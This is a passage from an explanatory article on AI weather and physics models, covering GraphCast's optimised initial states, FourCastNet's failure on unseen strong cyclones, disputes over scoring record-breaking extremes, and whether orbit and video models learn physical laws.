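Here xᵢ is the starting state after i adjustments, η sets the size of each adjustment, and L is the forecast's total error compared with ERA5. The initial x₀ came from ERA5. The researchers fitted the starting state to the first two days of weather, then lengthened the period by three days at a time.

They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they extended the fit to 32 days. These forecasts were as accurate after 15 days as ordinary ones after 5. The extended forecasts stayed above the usual threshold of 0.6 for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

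Every adjusted state, however, depended on the weather it was supposed to predict. A simple chaotic rule shows why this matters. The rule starts with a number between 0 and 1, records heads if the number is at least a half and tails if not, doubles it, drops any whole part, and repeats. Starting from 0.5625, it gives heads, tails, tails, heads. For any sequence of coin tosses, however long, some starting number reproduces it, because the number's binary digits can encode the tosses. Finding that number after the tosses does not show whether anyone could have predicted them.

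GraphCast has much less freedom than this. The adjusted inputs contain about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they have to match, so the researchers could not simply store the answer in them. But chaos lets small adjustments have large effects. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, and at that rate a change to the starting state would grow 16,000-fold in two weeks. The optimisation can use this growth to steer the forecast back towards the real weather, whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

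The forecasts fitted to 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30, but this isn't evidence of real foresight. The fit had brought them close to the true weather on day 14, and a forecast that is nearly right on one day stays good for some time afterwards.

Vonich and Hakim tried to separate the two kinds of correction by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21%, at a lead time of four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same lead time, and some forecasts got worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems specific to GraphCast. The comparison may underestimate how much of the benefit carried over, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting states and has no input for vertical wind. It may also overestimate how much carried over, since both models learned from ERA5 and could share that dataset's errors.

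Some of the corrections seem to fix errors in ERA5. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other studies have found that circulation too weak in ERA5. But adding the average correction to every starting state cut the forecast error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each starting date.

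Vonich and Hakim conclude that the atmosphere's large scales are probably predictable for at least a month, and that small-scale errors may affect them only weakly. Their results show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for that long from some starting state, but not that the information needed to choose that state existed at the start. GraphCast is also a poor test of how much small-scale errors matter, because it does not reproduce their fast growth. Two harder tests still to be done are running the adjusted states in a physics-based model that has the butterfly effect, and choosing the states from observations made before the forecast began. Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet knows how to choose them that way in time for a real forecast.

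### What an incomplete record can teach

A network can learn how the recorded variables usually change together, including the average influence of whatever the record omits. This is enough to forecast large-scale weather a few days ahead better than models that calculate more of the physics. Meteorologists have long left out some physics on purpose. For example, many physics-based models exclude sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather, whereas thunderstorms and gusts do affect it.

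The patterns the network learns depend on the missing processes continuing to behave as they did in the training data. Two states can look identical in that data but differ in unrecorded details, and the network must treat them the same. In theory, when the fast variables are removed from a system, the slow ones behave as if they depended on their own past and received random pushes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest building this memory and randomness into future models. This could restore realistic uncertainty, but it would not recover the lost details.

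The problem is likely to be most serious when conditions change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite simple learned models with missing variables that failed to reproduce how a system responds to an outside influence. Climate models trained on data averaged over a day or over 100 km may fail in the same way. Larger training sets do not necessarily help. Aurora still lacks the butterfly effect despite being trained on a wide mixture of forecasts, reanalyses and climate simulations.

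The missing butterfly effect probably matters little for today's weather forecasts. Selz estimates that it would begin to dominate only if errors in the starting state fell to 10–20% of their current size. If measurements ever became that good, forecasters who relied on the spread of an AI model's forecasts would be too confident. They could not detect the problem from the scores of earlier forecasts, because larger starting errors had hidden it.

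## Forecasting record-breaking weather

The reanalysis data that weather models learn from also lack any event that did not happen while instruments were recording. An event that occurs once a century on average has a 69% chance of not occurring in the 37 years from 1979 to 2015, a common training period. Meteorologists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the record contains no example. A gray swan is out of distribution for a model trained on that record, meaning that it differs from everything in the training data in some way that matters.

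A physics-based model solves equations that still apply when weather breaks historical records, whereas an AI model learns only from examples. The AI model might still learn from weaker storms how pressure, wind and heat depend on one another, and use this to forecast a stronger storm correctly. Researchers disagree about whether AI models do this, partly because they disagree about how to score forecasts of rare events.

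### Training without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deleted strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet and tested it on even stronger ones. They chose FourCastNet, which predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead, because it is cheap to train. A tropical cyclone is stronger the lower the air pressure at its centre, so they sorted the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 by the lowest pressure at sea level anywhere in the tropics. They then built five training sets:

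| Training set | Data left out |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All times with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, about 25% of the data |
| Random | The same amount, drawn at random from times without strong cyclones |
| No strong West Pacific cyclones | Times with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical West Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Times with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

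In ERA5, 988 hPa roughly corresponds to a Category 3 cyclone on the five-step hurricane scale. The researchers used the random set to test whether a smaller training set alone hurts performance. They trained five networks on each set, each starting from different random parameters, for 25 in total.

The test storms were the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call these Category 5, though more storms in those years reached Category 5 on the official scale, which uses wind speed. They ran each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states of the atmosphere.

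Hurricane Lee, one of the storms, had its winds strengthen by 140 km/h within a day in 2023. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the networks trained on the full set predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day late. The networks trained on the random set did about as well. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at once and then recover slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

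The pattern was the same over all 20 storms. When started from a storm that was still weak, the networks without strong cyclones in their training data tracked it for about a day. The predicted storms then almost stopped strengthening near 988 hPa, the edge of the training data, and barely got below 980 hPa. When started from a storm that was already below 988 hPa, the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

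These networks performed about as well as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. The usual scores would therefore not have revealed the problem, and the forecasts showed no sign of it.

### What transfers between storms

The training data without strong cyclones still included pressures below 988 hPa, in mid-latitude winter storms. These did not help FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when moist air rises and condenses, and its strongest winds blow near the centre. A winter storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its pressure and winds are much less closely linked. FourCastNet receives the whole state of the atmosphere, so learning from low pressures in one kind of storm helps little with the other.

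Training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped the networks forecast them in another. The networks trained without strong West Pacific cyclones predicted that all the West Pacific test storms would strengthen, and the pressure in many of their predicted storms fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on all the data. The networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also did much better on Atlantic storms than those trained on no strong cyclones.

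Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly contain the location, and a network could have learned that strong cyclones occur in only one ocean. The Atlantic test was easier because about 51% of the strong-cyclone data came from the West Pacific and only 9% from the North Atlantic, so most of the strong examples remained in training.

The researchers also checked whether the predicted storms obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the forces in a tropical cyclone nearly balance:

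g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here r is the distance from the centre, V the speed of the wind around it, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, g gravity, and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push on the circling air. Cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this equation. The forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, to about the same degree whether or not the network's training data included strong cyclones.

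The networks trained on the full set therefore forecast strong cyclones fairly well without reproducing the balance of forces inside them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the other networks failed mainly because they lacked examples, and that enforcing the balance might not have helped.

The experiment covers one type of event and one model from 2022. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but the team lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with those models.

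### A global test on local records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared AI and physics-based models on a much larger set of events. The study took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 as local records, and looked at later cases that broke them (summarised in Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the record*). The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which chains three networks for successive parts of a 15-day forecast. The physics-based model was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast.

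The AI models did well overall but underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. Their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues took this as evidence that AI weather models are structurally limited in extrapolating to unprecedented conditions. A reply appeared in June 2026 and several more in October. Most questioned how the study scored the forecasts.

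### Why an average forecast misses records

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each predict a single value for every place and time, and training on squared or absolute error keeps that value near the middle of the possible outcomes.

Suppose a place has a record high of 42 °C, and tomorrow's high will be either 36 or 44 °C with equal probability. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40 °C, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. Over many such days, this forecast is 4 degrees too low half the time and 4 degrees too high the other half, so its average error is zero. But an evaluator who keeps only the days that broke the record will find that the forecast was 4 degrees too low every time.

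Van Velthoven and colleagues prove the general case. If Y is the outcome, μ the ideal average forecast and u the record, the average error on days that break the record is:

E[μ − Y | Y > u] = μ − E[Y | Y > u] < 0

The result is negative because discarding the lower outcomes raises the average of the rest. A higher u discards more outcomes, so the shortfall grows. If the possible highs follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, a forecast of 40 °C is on average 3.1 degrees too low on days above 42 °C and 4.7 degrees too low on days above 44 °C. Even a perfect forecast of the average would therefore have errors that grow with the margin, so such errors do not by themselves show that a model cannot extrapolate.

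However, this argument does not explain why HRES did better. HRES calculates one possible future instead of an average. In the example, an ideal single run would give 36 on half of the record days and 44 on the other half. It would be 4 degrees too low on average, the same as the constant forecast of 40, but its mean squared error would be 32 instead of 16. With equally good information, the average forecast would therefore have a lower mean squared error even on record days.

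HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have forecast heat records too often, which would improve its score if the evaluation ignored forecast records that did not occur. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. A weather service judged only on days when a disaster happened would do best by predicting a disaster every day.

### Scores that count false alarms

A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probabilities. The simplest example for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score:

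score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If a record has a 10% chance of being broken, a 10% forecast has an expected score of 0.09 and a 50% forecast has an expected score of 0.25. If the evaluator looks only at days when the record was broken, the 50% forecast scores better than the 10% forecast, and a 100% forecast scores best.

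Another proper score also covers how far the weather exceeds the record:

score = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz, for z from the record upwards

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, x is the actual temperature, and 1(x ≤ z) is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. In the example with a record of 42 °C, three forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast | Days that reach 44 °C | Days that reach 36 °C | All days |
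|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 °C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 44 °C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 36 or 44 °C, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The forecast of 44 looks perfect when judged only on record days, but the forecast that gives the true probabilities has the best score over all days.

A proper score needs a probability, which the disputed models do not produce. In the June reply, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) therefore converted each model's forecasts into probabilities based on the outcomes that usually followed them. For example, if 36 and 44 followed forecasts of 40 equally often, a forecast of 40 would become an even chance of either. After this step, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records in 2020 for every variable and lead time tested.

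That result measures how much information a forecast contains, and a user who takes the forecast at face value would not get the benefit. The researchers also fitted the conversion to the same year they scored it on. In practice, a forecaster would have to fit it to earlier years, and the conversion would then assign zero probability to anything more extreme than those years contained.

In October, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared several scores on the same forecasts. They took three AI models and HRES for 2022, started them all from the same data, and counted how each one handled local records. For heat, the results over all lead times were:

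| Model | Records it missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

On observed records alone, HRES generally had the smallest errors, as Zhang, Fischer and colleagues had found. On a version of squared error that also counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. HRES forecast 1.52 heat records for each one that occurred, which helps explain its smaller errors on record days. But it forecast cold and wind records about as often as they occurred and still had the smallest errors on them, so over-forecasting cannot fully explain its advantage. The researchers note that the data they used as the truth are closely tied to HRES, which may have favoured it slightly.

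The score that favoured the AI models isn't neutral either, because it penalises false alarms more than missed records. If the record is 42, a forecast of 44 gets a penalty of 12 when the high is 40, but a forecast of 40 gets a penalty of only 4 when the high is 44. A city more concerned about an unannounced heatwave than a needless warning would want the opposite weighting. Biegert and colleagues found that the models were about equally informative about records and differed mainly in how often they forecast them.

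### Ensembles and the records of 2022

In an ensemble forecast, the share of members that break a record serves as the probability that the record will fall. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The AI systems were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google's WeatherNext 2, and GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast. The researchers defined records as the monthly extremes at each location in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021, which covers all of the models' training data.

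The researchers scored all cases, including those in which no record fell. They then repeated the test with thresholds beyond the record, measured in standard deviations of the monthly extreme from year to year. The table gives the range of improvement over ECMWF's ensemble across the four AI systems:

| | At the record, 2 days ahead | At the record, 10 days ahead | 2 standard deviations beyond, 2 days ahead |
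|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 2–10% | 55–62% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 9–17% | 20–42% |

The AI systems' growing advantage on heat is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 cases went two standard deviations beyond the record, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted heat that extreme 8.3 times as often as it occurred, so the AI systems' advantage came mostly from fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases, three of the four AI systems did worse than the ensemble. The result for cold is firmer, because there were 203 cases that far beyond the record and all four AI systems did better on them than the ensemble. WeatherNext 2 had about half the ensemble's error.

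Wind was harder for the AI systems. When forecasting record-level winds two days ahead, three of them did 16–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble, while GenCast-mini did 29% worse. When forecasting winds two standard deviations beyond the record ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 also did about 5% worse than the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the ensemble throughout.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) studied heat in the same year on a finer grid, using WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. For the heatwave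 that reached London on 19 July 2022, every ECMWF member was still too cool 12 hours beforehand, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

Weather services usually correct an ensemble for its known errors before they use it. When Wessel and colleagues did this with a standard statistical method, ECMWF's ensemble missed only 9–16% of the records, about as few as the AI models. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14%. The AI models still did better on the proper scores.

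Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any between 1979 and 2017. But according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021, so it may already have trained on temperatures as high as some of these records.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

Some evaluators compare forecasts with ERA5, while others use ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from. The two datasets often differ on whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

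The choice of reference data can reverse the ranking of two forecasting models. Van Velthoven and colleagues evaluated two-day forecasts of the 2020 heat records identified in ERA5. Measured against ERA5, the typical error was 1.42 °C for GraphCast and 2.27 °C for HRES. Measured against the operational analysis, the same forecasts had typical errors of 1.40 °C for GraphCast and 0.87 °C for HRES. Each model had the lower error when measured against the data it used, ERA5 for GraphCast's training and the operational analysis for HRES's starting conditions.

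Part of the AI advantage on heat may come from the choice of reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined their records with ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of ECMWF's newer forecast model. When they scored the ensembles against the operational analysis instead, three of the four AI systems generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the record threshold, though most did better on more extreme heat.

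Weather stations are a more independent check, although both datasets include their readings. Using 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, while GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than those measured against the operational analysis, but they are probably the most trustworthy numbers in the dispute.

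For wind, part of the original finding still holds when the dataset changes. On observed wind records in 2020, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with every dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used. Like the other comparisons on record days, this one does not count false alarms.

### Tracks and winds of tropical cyclones

Another October study, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's on 178 tropical cyclones. It measured how much probability each ensemble placed near the storm's actual position. Most of the researchers work at the insurer AXA.

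FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, and an operational GenCast did better on 78%. A GenCast trained only on ERA5 did better than the ensemble on 68% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023.

The AI models still underestimated peak winds. Both operational models first learned from ERA5, which has the same bias, and further training on the operational analysis did not remove it.

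Accurate track forecasts are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare. Sun and colleagues' networks predicted the paths of strong cyclones about equally well whether or not they had trained on any. The networks did not capture the storms' strength, which is also the weak point of the newer ensembles. Chalumeau and colleagues studied only storms that occurred, so they could not count false alarms.

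### Events with no precedent anywhere

A local record is often ordinary weather somewhere else. In July 2022 the United Kingdom recorded its first temperature of 40 °C, but a model trained on global data has many examples of such heat in other countries. Forecasting that heat in London may resemble how Sun and colleagues' networks used strong cyclones in one ocean to forecast strong cyclones in another. A model can therefore do well on local records and still fail on an event unlike anything in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Wessel and colleagues write that their results do not rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly.

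The ensembles' success on heat records is thus compatible with the failure of the networks trained without strong cyclones. To test the ensembles on new events, researchers would have to retrain them without similar events from any region. Tests of protein models have the same problem, since a protein that is new to the database may have close relatives in it. Heat may also be an easier case than cyclones, because temperature varies smoothly and a hotter day may differ less from a hot one than a Category 5 storm does from a Category 2. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

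The replies also give little evidence about forecasts in a changed climate. Their tests cover 2020, 2022 and 2025, all within a few years of the end of the models' training data, and by mid-century much larger parts of the world may have weather that no record contains. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and colleagues in which AI models kept fairly robust skill in short-range forecasts under climate change. But that skill may not extend to extremes, since FourCastNet still forecast ordinary days well when it had lost the ability to forecast strong cyclones.

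The risk is greater for AI climate emulators, which scientists hope to use to simulate long periods of weather and estimate how often very rare events occur, since the real record is too short. If an emulator's storms stop strengthening at the intensity of the strongest storms in its training data, as FourCastNet's did, a thousand simulated years would contain too few storms above that limit and add no reliable information about the worst ones.

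A common remedy is to give rare events more weight in training, but this requires that the data contain some. Sun and colleagues consider it more promising to simulate extreme storms with physics-based models and add them to the training set. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a partly physics-based model to turn an ordinary hurricane into a storm deeper than Hurricane Sandy, but its method does not estimate how likely such a storm is. Nobody has yet worked out how to insert simulated storms into realistic global weather without causing unphysical forecasts. Even if someone did, the model would learn about the worst storms from equations that people wrote, because no instrument has recorded such storms.

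## Whether models of orbits and video learn physical laws

Planetary orbits are better than weather for testing whether a model has learned a physical law, because nobody can write down the exact rule that the recorded weather variables follow. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, researchers can use it to simulate as many orbits as they like, and the record of an undisturbed orbit can be described in only about 1,900 bits.

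A network trained on orbits could "learn the law" in different senses. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move on ellipses, and his rules predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same force accounts for tides and falling apples. A network might predict positions accurately, as Kepler's rules do, without computing anything like a force. It might compute a quantity that tracks the force, which a researcher could read out of its internal activations. Or it might generalise as if the law held, giving answers to new problems that follow from the force. A network that does one of these may not do the others.

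### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They listed the positions of the sun and planets, recorded either every week or every six months, as one sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 AU (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun), and the model predicted the next bin as a language model predicts the next token. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

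To find out whether the network had gone beyond Kepler, Vafa and colleagues examined what it concludes from very little data, which is where a learner's inductive bias shows. In Newtonian mechanics, everything about an orbit's future follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had absorbed this should, when it learns a new task from a few examples, prefer answers that depend only on the state. The probe works as follows:

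1. Invent a task whose answer depends only on the state, such as three times the planet's x position minus half its y velocity.
2. Calculate the answer for a small set of orbits, and train a copy of the network a little further on them, which is called fine-tuning.
3. Record the copy's answers for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 different tasks, starting from the original network each time.
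5. For pairs of orbits, measure how similar the answers were over all the tasks.
6. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly, and compare the two sets of similarities.

For orbits a and b, the similarity is:

similarity(a, b) = −average over tasks of [answer(a) − answer(b)]²

The probe checks only whether orbits in nearly the same state get nearly the same answers. It does not mark any single answer as right or wrong, because many functions of the state fit a few examples. For example, a weekly record and a six-monthly record of the same planet contain very different numbers, but if both end at the same moment, they end in the same state, so every task has the same answer for both.

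The network did badly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the force itself. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, its predictions of the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five separate samples of solar systems, the search returned:

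| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas omit distance, and as written, the force they give never varies by more than a factor of two. The particular sines and cosines mean little, since a program that must return a formula will find one for almost any set of numbers. The more important result is that the formula changed from sample to sample, while the same search on the oracle's answers returned the correct law every time.

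The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair, because the oracle received the masses and the network had to infer them from positions. Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 AU, a third of the width of one bin, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on the sequences. This could explain why the network got the size of the force wrong, but not why its force did not depend on distance, which the positions give directly.

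Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest that networks instead learn only as much as they need to predict the next step. The researchers trained five types of network on 20 million games to predict the next move, and the networks' top prediction was legal about 90% of the time or more. But the probe showed that the networks did not reliably treat different games that had reached the same board position as equivalent. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

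The same reasoning applies to the orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse and Kepler's rules predicted it exactly. The training data fit Newton's account and Kepler's equally well, so the loss did not push the network to compute a force, much as training on a reanalysis does not push a weather model to reproduce the butterfly effect.

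### Smooth positions and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from examples that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours. Liu and colleagues searched the network that Vafa and colleagues had released for a direction in its internal numbers that corresponded to position. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds, which are a poor basis for calculating a distance.

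They measured how quickly such a map forms on a simpler problem, a point oscillating along a line:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^1.33

Here D is the amount of training data and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Reducing the number of bins helped far more than enlarging the network's internal lists of numbers, but bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

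The network can also be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers rather than bins. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions in the training input largely fixed this, because the network learned to correct for a slightly wrong history. With the right amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers beat those that used bins at every training set size.

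Even this did not produce Newton's law. To get it, Liu and colleagues also had to limit how far back the network could look. Newton's law needs only two recent positions:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (GM/|r|³) r(t) Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. A linear formula applied to the network's activations recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 when the context was two positions long, and about 0.9 when it was 100. The longer context gave almost perfect readings of the ellipse's properties, such as its length and width (R² about 0.998), while the shorter one gave only rough readings.

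The network that worked like Kepler also forecast better, as one would expect from the formula. For the circular orbit used here, with radius 1, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, gravity shifts the planet by only 0.04 per step. If each position has an error of 0.01, extending a line through two positions gives an error of about 0.022, more than half the size of that shift. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages the errors out. A developer who selects models by forecast accuracy would therefore choose the Kepler-like network, which does not use the force.

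Recovering the force from the activations with an R² of 0.999 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rearranging the formula shows that the force is proportional to r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt), the predicted position minus twice the current one plus the previous one. If the activations contain all three positions, a linear readout can compute the force's components from them, even if the network never computed the force to make its prediction. But the strength of the force is not a linear combination of these positions, and the readout recovered that too.

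Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so their result concerns what a network represents, not how it handles new tasks. They speculate that a network that has learned Newton's law would predict situations unlike its training data. Their problem was also easier, with one planet, one time step and the same sun in every example, so the networks did not have to infer any mass.

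The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* describes these assumptions as general ones that contain little knowledge of the law, but holds that learning the law without them is impossible. "Impossible" is too strong for the bins, since more data did improve the map, though with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues chose to use two positions because they knew that Newton's equation is second-order, so position and velocity are enough to determine what happens next. Although the training data contained no human writing, the assumption that moved the network from ellipses to forces came from people who already knew the law.

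### Familiar, recombined and unfamiliar videos

Unlike an orbit model, a video model has to infer the positions of objects from pixels. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used a physics simulator to make simple videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air under gravity. Their models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. Since the balls were plain coloured discs, a program could measure their speeds in the generated videos.

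For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest of the main models had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos with sizes and speeds in the training range. The simulator's own videos, measured the same way, had an error of 0.010, so the model was almost as accurate as the simulator by this measure. On sizes and speeds outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. Neither using larger models nor training on 3 million videos instead of 30,000 reliably reduced the error outside that range.

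Kang and colleagues trained one model only on fast balls, with speeds of 2.5 to 4, and then showed it the start of a video with a slower one. In the video the model generated, the ball tended to speed up to match the training data. When they added mirror-image training videos, with balls moving right to left, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the third frame, probably because a reversed video was the closest match in the training data. They call this reliance on similar training examples case-based generalisation. Similarly, the storms predicted by Sun and colleagues' weather networks stopped strengthening near the limit of the training data.

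Videos of fast balls fit both the rule that a ball keeps its speed and the rule that balls move at speeds between 2.5 and 4. People know to prefer the first rule because they have watched many other things move, but these models had trained only on discs.

Kang and colleagues' model handled gaps within its training range better than cases beyond it. When they left out a middle range of speeds, the model handled the missing speeds correctly if the gap was narrow, but drifted to faster or slower speeds if it was wide. For collisions, it did well on combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples and badly on those outside them.

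The models did better still at recombining familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight types of object, including jars, bars and balls, and put four in each scene, which allows 70 combinations. People then judged the models' videos of 10 combinations left out of training. With 6 combinations in training, 67% of the videos looked physically wrong, compared with 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the volume of data. The experiment doesn't fully separate variety from volume, because each added combination brought another 100,000 videos, but the hundredfold increase in videos of single balls had helped very little.

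Another experiment shows which features the models use to find the closest case. A model trained on red balls and blue squares was given the start of a video of a blue ball, and it turned the ball into a blue square in all 1,400 tests of this kind. In similar tests, colour took precedence over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. Colour has no effect on how a ball moves, so a physicist would rank speed first.

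Some errors came from the limited resolution of the videos, not from the models. When a ball was about as wide as the gap below it, whether it passed through or got stuck could depend on a difference of less than a pixel. Training on those videos could not settle such cases, because the frames did not record that difference.

### Real footage

Simulated discs look nothing like the videos on which commercial models train, so failures on simulated discs may be weak evidence about commercial models. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues built a test called Physics-IQ by filming 66 real scenes, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed every scene twice with three cameras, producing 396 eight-second videos. Each model received either the first three seconds of a video or a single frame from the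 end of that clip, usually with a written description that did not give away the outcome, and generated the next five seconds.

The scores measure how closely generated videos match real ones in where, when and how much things move, and in their pixels. Two real recordings of the same scene never match exactly, since a domino may fall a little differently each time, so Motamed and colleagues set the level of agreement between two real recordings at 100%. The best model scored 29.5%. A model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked.

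The number is out of date because the models tested were from 2024, including OpenAI's Sora and Runway's Gen 3. The method also penalizes a generated video that is physically possible but differs from the filmed outcome. And a single frame shows that a domino is tilting but not how fast, so even a model that had learned the mechanics perfectly would have to guess the speed.

### A hanging lamp in an earthquake

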